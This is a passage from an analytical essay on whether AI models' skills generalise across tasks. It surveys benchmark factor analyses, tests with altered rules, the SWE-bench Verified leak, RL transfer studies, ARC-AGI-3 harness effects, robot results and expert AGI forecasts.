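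### Why a common factor doesn't prove transfer

A large first factor can appear even when learning one thing does not help a model with another, which limits its importance as evidence.

Models' scores in different subjects can correlate perfectly even if training on one subject never helps with another. Suppose there is no such transfer, and three models are trained on separate texts about law, chemistry and cookery. The smallest is trained on a million pages per subject, the next on ten million and the largest on a hundred million. If each tenfold increase in pages on a subject raises a model's score in that subject by 20 points, the models might score 30, 50 and 70 in each subject. Every correlation between subjects would then be exactly 1, and a single component would explain all the variance.

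Real models differ in much the same way. Developers usually train bigger models with more computation, and often on more text, so those models process more material on every subject and can store more of it. Ruan and colleagues found that within model families whose members share a design and a training method, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor and its number of weights. These findings fit both a shared ability that grows with scale and my example of the three imaginary readers equally well.

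Epoch AI warns that correlations between tests are also higher when the results span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. If a 2020 model fails at both chess puzzles and tax returns and a 2025 model succeeds at both, that is only weak evidence that the two skills are related.

Factor analysis can also miss real transfer. It uses only differences between models, so if learning grammar had improved every model's programming by the same amount, the correlations would not reveal it.

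Epoch AI described two possible worlds that would look almost the same on the available scores alone. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and do so because customers want models that can do many things.

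Epoch AI's second component slightly supports the contingent world. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model works through a long task, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of video, vision and very difficult mathematics. A colleague of the analyst who found this pattern recognised it as Claude. The five models with the most "Claudiness" were four versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, while the five with the least, including GPT-5, all came from OpenAI. Anthropic had put a lot of effort into programming and computer use, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, so it isn't strong evidence. Epoch AI gave more weight to the large sums that developers were spending on specialised training data, though developers might spend that money even if such training carries over well to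 other tasks.

In the contingent scenario, general-purpose models could still keep improving at almost everything, but only while developers could afford to pay for each improvement. A forecaster who looked only at rising scores would correctly predict broad improvement in either scenario, but would not know how well the models would do on a task that nobody had paid to improve them on.

To tell the two possibilities apart, Epoch AI suggested finding a test of something unusual that had not leaked into any model's training, and checking whether scores on it followed the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual. A controlled experiment would be more convincing. A laboratory could train two models of the same size on the same total amount of text, including the same chemistry texts. The rest of the text would be law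 for the first model and something believed to be irrelevant for the second. If the first model then did better at chemistry, the law texts would be the likely reason. The comparison between T0 and an otherwise identical model was close to this experiment, though it covered only a few types of language task.

Burnell and colleagues' data include a similar but rougher comparison. OpenAI had further trained several sizes of GPT-3 to follow instructions. On the reasoning factor, where 0 is about average for the 29 models, the largest version scored −0.02 before this training and one of its trained successors scored 3.58. The smallest version's reasoning score hardly changed, from −0.57 to −0.54, but its score for predicting text fell from −0.51 to −4.00. OpenAI may have changed other things between these versions, but the harm to the small model resembles what Wei and colleagues found with FLAN,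 and a single "general ability" score would not have revealed it.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Researchers can also study a single model by slightly changing the rules of a task. A model that has learned a general method should perform about as well under the new rules as under the old ones, while one that has mainly learned what usually comes next in familiar examples should do worse.

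Wu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in a different base, such as base 9. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and addition works the way it is taught in school for base 10, except that a column carries over when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, we start with 7 + 5, which is one nine and three more, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 is 6, so the answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it would be 62.

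Other tasks included:

- judging whether the opening moves of a chess game are legal when the knights and bishops have swapped places;
- running or writing programs in a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0;
- drawing logical conclusions from statements that are false in the real world;
- finding the finger positions for a chord on a guitar with one or two strings retuned.

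A model might fail because it hadn't understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler question to check for this. In base 9, for example, they asked which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the originals. The other three models tested, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, also did worse. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

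The pattern of mistakes suggests that the models relied partly on familiarity. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but much rarer. They were also better at logic when the premises were true, although that shouldn't affect what follows from them. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap with base 10 but left it large in three of the four other bases.

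Two of the tasks were close to Microsoft's examples. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write code for a drawing, it could produce a recognisable house, penguin, unicorn or cake. When they asked for the same object upside down or on its side, it often drew the house and the penguin the right way up, and its drawings of the unicorn and the cake got worse. It had understood the instruction well enough to place a separate line correctly. GPT-4 was also worse at naming a particular note of a famous tune when the tune was in an unusual key. This result is harder to interpret, because a musician might also need an extra step, recalling the tune in its usual key and then converting it.

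But on most of the altered tasks the models did better than chance, and models that were better at the ordinary version were usually better at the altered one too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and that ordinary test scores are still useful. Many people would also make mistakes in base 11. Wu and colleagues believe people would do well with enough time, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

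McCoy and colleagues started with what pretraining rewards and worked out where this should cause mistakes. They predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. One such task is reversing the order of a list of words, which is no harder when the result is nonsense.

GPT-4 reversed the words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. In another test, it decoded a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and got 51% right when the hidden text was likely and 13% when it was not.

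GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. A cipher that moves letters by 13 places appears over a hundred times more often on the internet than one that moves them by 12. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sentence in the 13-place cipher, it correctly decoded it as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". When they gave it the same sentence in the 12-place cipher, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

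These results show that GPT-4 could succeed at a common form of a task and fail at a rare form of the same task. It therefore probably handled a narrower range of unfamiliar tasks than its exam results suggested.

Both teams tested models from 2023. OpenAI later introduced o1, which it had trained specifically for reasoning. McCoy's group repeated many of its tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) and found that o1 substantially outperformed earlier models on many of them but still did better when the text or the task was common. The extra training had therefore improved the skills without removing their dependence on familiarity. o1 is now two years old, and the study doesn't show how large the effect is in 2026 models. If newer models make almost no mistakes on these tasks, researchers would need harder ones to find out whether the dependence is still there.

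### When the test questions leak

Familiarity is a bigger problem when a model has been trained on the test itself. Developers collect training text from the web, where many tests and their answers are public. A single collection could easily include questions about law, medicine and programming, and larger models are better at memorising their training text. Leaked questions could therefore raise a model's scores in many subjects at once, with the largest models gaining most, which would look like a general ability that grows with size.

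One well-documented leak involves a programming test called SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed. It has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests the model can't see. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024, after experienced engineers had checked the problems, and developers soon used it to advertise new models.

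In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82. This is about 16% of the whole set, though the engineers didn't audit the other 362 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't mentioned.

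These flaws made the leak easier to notice. If a problem is almost impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model that passes it has probably seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that wasn't clearly specified in the description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this setting was added around version 4.1 of the software, which the model had apparently learned from the published release notes.

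OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, with up to 15 rounds of questions per problem. Each model could reproduce parts of some descriptions or solutions. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave details of one solution, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code.

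OpenAI didn't calculate how much the leak had raised scores. The 31 suspicious successes equal 6.2 percentage points on a test of 500 problems, and the best published score had risen by 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the previous six months. The leak may not have caused the rise, since GPT-5.2 may have guessed some answers and earlier models may have solved some of the same problems. But a leak of that size could hide whether the newest models had become better programmers.

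The audit directly shows only that programming scores were unreliable. It matters for judging breadth because developers report results on many public tests, and the same problem can affect any test whose questions and answers are online. Wu and colleagues had used altered tasks partly for this reason. For example, they tested addition in base 9, where a memorised base 10 answer to 27 + 35 doesn't help.

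Replacing a leaked test is also difficult. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which its questioning had found fewer and less serious leaks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

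## 2023 to 2026: How far skill carries over to other and new tasks

Drexler expected components trained in depth to do better than a single system trained on very different tasks. Even a test with no leaks or flawed questions would not settle this old dispute. The simplest way to check is to give both kinds of system the same job.

### General and specialised models at the same job

In early 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg built a language model for finance. *BloombergGPT* (2023) tested whether training on good financial text improves results on financial tasks. The model had about 50 billion weights and was trained on 569 billion tokens of financial and general text. Bloomberg tested it on five public financial tasks and 12 of its own, which involved picking out names or judging whether a text's tone was positive.

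According to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), BloombergGPT did significantly better than existing models on financial tasks and about as well on general ones. But the models it was compared with were not very strong. One of them, GPT-NeoX, had 20 billion weights and was trained on 472 billion tokens. BloombergGPT used about three times as much computation in training, which may explain some of its lead. Bloomberg's researchers didn't run GPT-3 themselves, and GPT-4 came out the same month as their paper. Two months later, *General-Purpose Solvers* noted that GPT-4 and its relatives had already beaten fine-tuned models on some language tasks, and treated their value for financial text as an open question.

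*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) makes a closer comparison in programming, because OpenAI had built both the general system and the specialised one. OpenAI trained the general system, o1, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It then made a specialised version of o1, called o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Engineers trained this version further on hard programming problems and designed a contest strategy by hand. They split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. They ran these programs on inputs the model had also written and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. A scoring formula, tuned on earlier Olympiads, then chose up to 50 programs to submit.

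OpenAI also tested its systems on problems from CodeForces, a website that holds programming contests and rates the competitors.

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with no training in long reasoning | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2,214 | 98 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8 |

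Specialisation added 541 points to o1's rating. The next general model, o3, was rated another 510 points higher without any strategy designed for contests. On the Olympiad problems, o1-ioi had scored 213 points, in the middle of the human field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems and the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 396, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. It had learned some of the engineers' techniques by itself. When a solution was hard to check, it often also wrote a slow but simple program and compared the two outputs.

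The comparison shows that the advantage from engineering a model for one task can be short-lived. A company that had spent months adapting o1 to programming contests would have fallen behind a general model within a year. But OpenAI had trained o3 with much more computation than o1, so the comparison doesn't show that a general model beats a specialised one trained with the same amount of computation. It also isn't evidence of transfer from other subjects, since both systems had practised programming.

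General-purpose models seem to have displaced specialised systems less in biology. The best known of these systems is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a general-purpose model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions, for approved organisations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that, in one demonstration, Mythos found a new way to predict the structure of a whole capsid, the protein shell that can carry gene therapies into cells, and modelled 28 of 34 accurately. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* adds that Mythos did this by directing two open-source models.

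If those two were protein predictors, as seems likely, the general model worked out the method and used specialised systems for the prediction. This resembles Biomni and the division of labour that Drexler described in 2025, though a company's account of its own product is weak evidence. A general model that predicted structures as well as AlphaFold without using a similar system would be stronger evidence.

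### Training on problems with checkable answers

These comparisons show which system did better at a task, but not whether practice at one task helped with another. By 2025 the most important form of practice was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model receives a problem x with a known answer and writes a response y, which contains its reasoning and a final answer. A program then checks the final answer:

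r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer matches the known one, and 0 if it doesn't

Training adjusts the model's weights to raise its average reward. If a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, its average reward is 0.25. One common method scores each success as 0.75 above average and each failure as 0.25 below, then adjusts the weights to make responses like the successes more likely. Training thus reinforces whatever reasoning led to correct answers, without anyone showing the model how to reason.

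*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where this works: mathematics, code that has to pass tests, formal proofs, factual questions and games. Simon and Newell's example of a hard executive decision, drafting a sick-leave policy, is not on the list because no program can mark it right or wrong. If the gains stayed within fields where a program can check the answers, this expensive method would produce specialised systems rather than general ones.

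Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether skill in mathematics carries over to other tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by imitation, predicting the text of correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement and received only the final answers. The table gives average scores.

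| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 50 | 54 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30 | 45 | 51 |
| Conversation, following instructions and everyday facts | 46 | 21 | 53 |

(The published table gives 60 for the reinforcement model in the second row, but its four scores there average 51.)

Imitation and reinforcement both taught the model mathematics well, but imitation badly damaged its performance on ordinary tasks that need little reasoning, while reinforcement slightly improved it. The damage is negative transfer of the kind Drexler worried about. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 published models, though those models also differed in other ways.

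The second row overstates transfer. The untrained model scored 10.7% on the planning test, while every trained version scored at least 65%, including those trained by imitation. Such a large and uniform jump may mean that the original model wasn't presenting its answers correctly. On the other three tests, the average rose from 37 to 46 with reinforcement and hardly at all with imitation.

The same planning test distorts the index that Huan and colleagues used to measure transfer. They divided the average percentage gain on the other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics and multiplied by 100. A second imitation model, which learned from shorter solutions, scored 741 on this index for other kinds of reasoning, compared with 80 for the reinforcement model. Its index was so high because its planning score had risen from a very low start and its mathematics had barely improved,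 not because it had transferred nine times as much.

Huan and colleagues suggested that imitation forces a model to adopt another model's way of writing, whereas reinforcement works with responses the model already produces. They compared each trained model's word-by-word predictions with the original model's and found that reinforcement had changed them much less than imitation had. The words reinforcement affected most included logical ones such as "But" and "So". The explanation fits less well with a second measure, which tracked how far activity inside the network had shifted. On the tests that needed little reasoning, this activity had shifted almost equally far in the two models, yet one scored 53 and the other 21.

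Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the subject as well as the reward. They trained copies of a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies practised competition mathematics, and a program checked their answers. Others practised answering open-ended chat requests, and their responses were scored by a reward model, a separate network that has learned from people's preferences to predict which response they would like better.

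| Practice | Mathematics | Programming | Advanced science | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 59 | 43 | 27 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 80 | 83 | 43 | 64 |
| Chat, reward model | 79 | 82 | 49 | 79 |
| Half of each, reward model for both | 79 | 81 | 49 | 77 |

Training on mathematics problems, which included almost no programming, raised the programming score by 24 points. Training on chat raised it by the same amount, and improved mathematics as much as training on mathematics did. The particular subject therefore can't have mattered much, so the programming gain is not good evidence of strong transfer from mathematics. A likely explanation is that pretraining had already given the model these skills, and almost any reinforcement taught it to use them more reliably. Yin and colleagues also found that most of the gains in checkable subjects appeared with only 1,000 prompts,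 which fits this explanation.

The gains in mathematics reflected better reasoning, not just better presentation. Reasoning errors fell from about 27% of answers to about 20%, while badly formatted answers had been rare from the start. But practice in mathematics didn't change the science score, and it improved conversation much less than practice in conversation did. Adding 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects didn't close that gap.

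Half-and-half training kept nearly all of both benefits, so these tasks did not interfere with each other the way Atari games had in DeepMind's early experiments. Yin and colleagues' models were all small, with at most 8 billion weights, and the result might differ in models that have already had far more reinforcement learning.

An October 2026 experiment shows how easily a researcher can overestimate transfer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, such as 2 for the claim that all prime numbers are odd. Its score on MATH-500, a set of problems it had not practised, rose from 13% to 65%. However, 42 of those 52 points came during an early imitation stage, and the paper acknowledges that the original score was low largely because the model hadn't put its answers in the required form. The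 other 10 points came from reinforcement learning and are better evidence of transfer, though only from one part of mathematics to another.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, draws a pessimistic conclusion from the progress of reasoning models. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it argues that developers can automate a field if, first, the pretrained model already knows a lot about it and, second, there is an exact way to check answers. Otherwise, progress has to wait until somebody pays for the data and the checking programs. This is close to what Epoch AI called the contingent world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. The programming scores in Yin's experiment count somewhat against the second condition, because Qwen improved without anyone checking its programs. They don't count against the first, since Qwen's pretraining data certainly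 included a lot of code.

### Puzzles and games designed to be new

If a model already has most skills from pretraining, researchers have to test it on tasks that pretraining couldn't have taught it. Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles for this purpose in 2019. Each puzzle uses coloured grids and has its own rule. Mitchell and her colleagues later gave GPT-4 similar puzzles.

Progress was slow for five years. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%, partly by adjusting its weights on each puzzle's examples before answering. Pretraining alone helped little, even as models grew, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without long reasoning were still poor at the original puzzles in March 2026. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were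 the first language models to do well, by reasoning at length about each puzzle.

The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with half a minute for the first set. A team at NVIDIA won that year's competition with a small model trained on artificial puzzles, though its score was only 24%. By spring 2026, the foundation judged that leading reasoning models had become excellent at this kind of problem.

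ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. Players see a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and have a few controls but no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers rejected a game if it was too similar to another, meaning that one short program could solve both. They published 25 games and kept 110 harder ones private.

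The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person takes h actions to finish a level and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating people. A model that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes four levels out of five can score at most 67% on that game. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

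ARC-AGI-3 tests quick learning better than most benchmarks do. When it came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with only 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of neutral conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The foundation often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An ordinary person would not necessarily finish them all. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games. The private games are harder for people too, so Astra's 62.7% was probably already above the average tester's score.

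### Why another harness gave 99.9%

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games when the foundation ran it in a different harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

OpenAI had raised the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. This raised the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

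The foundation then added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use the memory features its maker designed for it. Astra's scores on the private games depended far more on the harness than on how much reasoning the model was allowed to do.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
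| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The article corrects a widespread comparison, repeated in The Next Web's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

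The better score is still evidence of the model's ability, because the adapter contains nothing about the games. It gives Astra a working memory, which people already have. Some other harnesses give much more specific help. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. That harness was a specialised system that used a general model. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with a general framework for building agents and a 50-line guide. This help is more specific than Astra's adapter but less specific than the specialised harness.

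In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. Astra's notes offer a partial explanation. It recorded positions, rules and plans in its own compact notation, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When another harness let it write programs, it built a route-finder for a maze game, then added separate programs for combat and for moving guards as it discovered them.

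Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account what a system knew beforehand, but a count of actions doesn't include Astra's vast training or the cost of running it. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game if it covered the 55 private games used for testing such models. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted.

### Whether practice on similar games explains the gains

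A developer could prepare a model for ARC-AGI without seeing the private games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this might work for the older puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent thousands of puzzles in the same style, has it solve them, checks the solutions with a program and trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that few in the private set would be unlike those the model had trained on.

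The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two sets, whether or not anyone intended it. Its main published evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. Gemini still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC-AGI's colour code, so it must have learned the code in training. This proves that Gemini was familiar with the format, but not that the familiarity produced its score, since a model could pick up the code from ordinary web pages about the puzzles.

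The drop in scores from ARC-AGI-2 to below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, where the grids move, also suggests that models could not infer new rules in general. But part of the drop came from the memory problem. With its memory intact, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which was not so far below the average person's score. The new games also required exploration, which the old puzzles did not.

The question is harder to settle for Astra. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the 25 public ones, so memorising the public games would not have helped much. Practising on a wide range of invented games might have, and OpenAI had about five months between the benchmark's release and Astra's. Outsiders can't check how it used that time. Results on the public games are even less trustworthy. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*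 (2026), which tested coding agents on those games, warns that newer models may have met them in training and could recognise them even with the names removed. This warning also applies to the 85.1% result.

Even if OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of invented games, Astra would still have had to discover the rules of each private game for itself, and it did so with fewer moves than people needed. That would be real generalisation, but within a family of small, predictable games with clear goals. The foundation thinks Astra made meaningful progress but that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. A useful test would be a new benchmark in an unfamiliar format, run with full memory on the day it comes out, before developers have had time to prepare.

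### Robots and other uneven results

Skills are hard to transfer between robots because their bodies differ. An instruction that closes one robot's gripper may not work on a robot with five fingers. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model can apply what it learns from one robot to another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a large shared collection of data from 22 kinds of robot, covering 527 skills. A model trained on the collection did better than the original method for a particular robot in four of five settings with little data. Where a robot had plenty of its own data, the shared model did not surpass a specialised one. Kaiser and colleagues similarly found in 2017 that joint training on language and images helps most where examples are scarce.

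In newer models, skills carry over further. *π0.7* (2026) reports that one model learned several tasks from some robots and could then do them on others for which it had no data on those tasks. This worked best for simple rearranging of objects, while tasks that need dexterity, such as folding laundry, were harder. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) reports training one model on humanoid robots, robot hands and two-armed machines together, with no obvious interference between them. It suggests that all these bodies have to deal with the same facts about objects, such as where a cup can be gripped. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) cautions that nobody can say how far such gains extend until researchers vary robots, tasks and surroundings systematically.

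A result from November 2026 is more surprising, because it came from a language model sold mainly for coding and office work. RoboDojo is a test in which an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, released in September. The company said in its announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that this was better than most systems built specifically to control robots. It also said that Fable could do robot tasks it had "never explicitly been trained" on, and showed it unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube with real robots.

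If independent tests confirm this, it will be one of the clearest cases of a general-purpose model overtaking specialised systems outside language. But the figures are the company's own, the test is a simulation, and some specialised systems still did better. A model "never explicitly trained" on particular tasks could also still have had a lot of training on other robot tasks, and such a large improvement in two months makes some kind of targeted work plausible.

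The other scores published with Fable 5.2 show that leading models rank differently on different tests. The table gives some of these scores that Journal du Net collected.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% |
| Scientific research tasks | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Reading charts | 73.4% | 64.4% | 71.0% |
| Operating a computer (partial credit) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
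| Very hard questions in many subjects, with tools | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% |
| Controlling a simulated robot | 64.9% | 39.4% | 29.8% |

Percentages on different tests can't be compared directly, but the models' rankings can. Fable 5.2 leads on every test in the table, as one would expect if the scores reflected a common ability, though Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it at automating business processes. Astra is ahead of Opus 5.5 in software, science and charts, but behind it on the other three tests.

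The high scores for operating a computer also need careful interpretation, because the test gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. A system that completed nine of the ten steps in every task could score 90% without finishing any task. The share of tasks completed from start to finish matters more to an employer who wants to hand over a whole job.

Astra's robot result is the most striking, because the model had learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed but scored less than 30% at controlling two simulated arms. The robot test requires accurate vision and fine movement, which ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out, so skill at working out the rules of a game may help very little. But Anthropic ran other companies' models, including Astra, in the same harness as its own. Two memory settings had tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3, so Astra might do considerably better in a harness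 that OpenAI had designed for it.

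## 2025 to 2026: Where expert forecasts of generality stand

Experts made most of their latest forecasts before GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games and before Fable 5.2 controlled simulated robots. The largest recent survey of researchers, the fourth round of Grace's survey, is also the most out of date. AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 but didn't publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

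These researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved from 2116 to 2098, so the gap between the two dates narrowed again, from 69 years to 56. AI Impacts still can't fully explain the gap. The HLMI question still didn't require a single system to do every task.

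The shift from 2047 to 2042 is small enough that the method of calculation could matter. Adamczewski (2024) explained in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the respondents' curves takes judgement. The change is therefore more informative than either date, provided that AI Impacts made the same choices both times.

The AI Impacts sample probably includes too few people from the companies that build the leading models, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used. This may make the forecast date later. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories. Laboratory staff see results first, but they also have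 more reason to believe in their own products, so a survey with more of them would not necessarily be more accurate.

### A forecast about one system

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Unlike the HLMI question, the panel's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) concerned "a commercially available AI system". To count as AGI, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

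The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The often-quoted expert forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional. Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. Without the condition, the chance probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, which may not come from the same experts.

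The panel's date for a machine that does office work is later than the researchers' date for machines that do all tasks, including physical ones. The requirement for a single system may not be the only reason, because the panel also includes economists and policy researchers, the definition requires the machine to beat very good professionals, and the question asks what other panellists will agree on. Somebody who expects AGI in 2040 and expects colleagues to take five more years to agree should answer 2045.

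Questions about agreement are easy to misread. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it revised an earlier report after readers found an error in how it had treated such a question. For example, every panellist could be certain that progress will be slow, yet predict that a fifth of the panel will describe it as rapid. That prediction would not mean that the panel sees a 20% chance of rapid progress.

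One advantage of the panel over AI Impacts' surveys is that the Institute questions the same people repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although models improved over those nine months, about three-quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their first answer. The question wasn't about generality, so their views on that may have changed by a different amount.

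### Why the Metaculus date moved later

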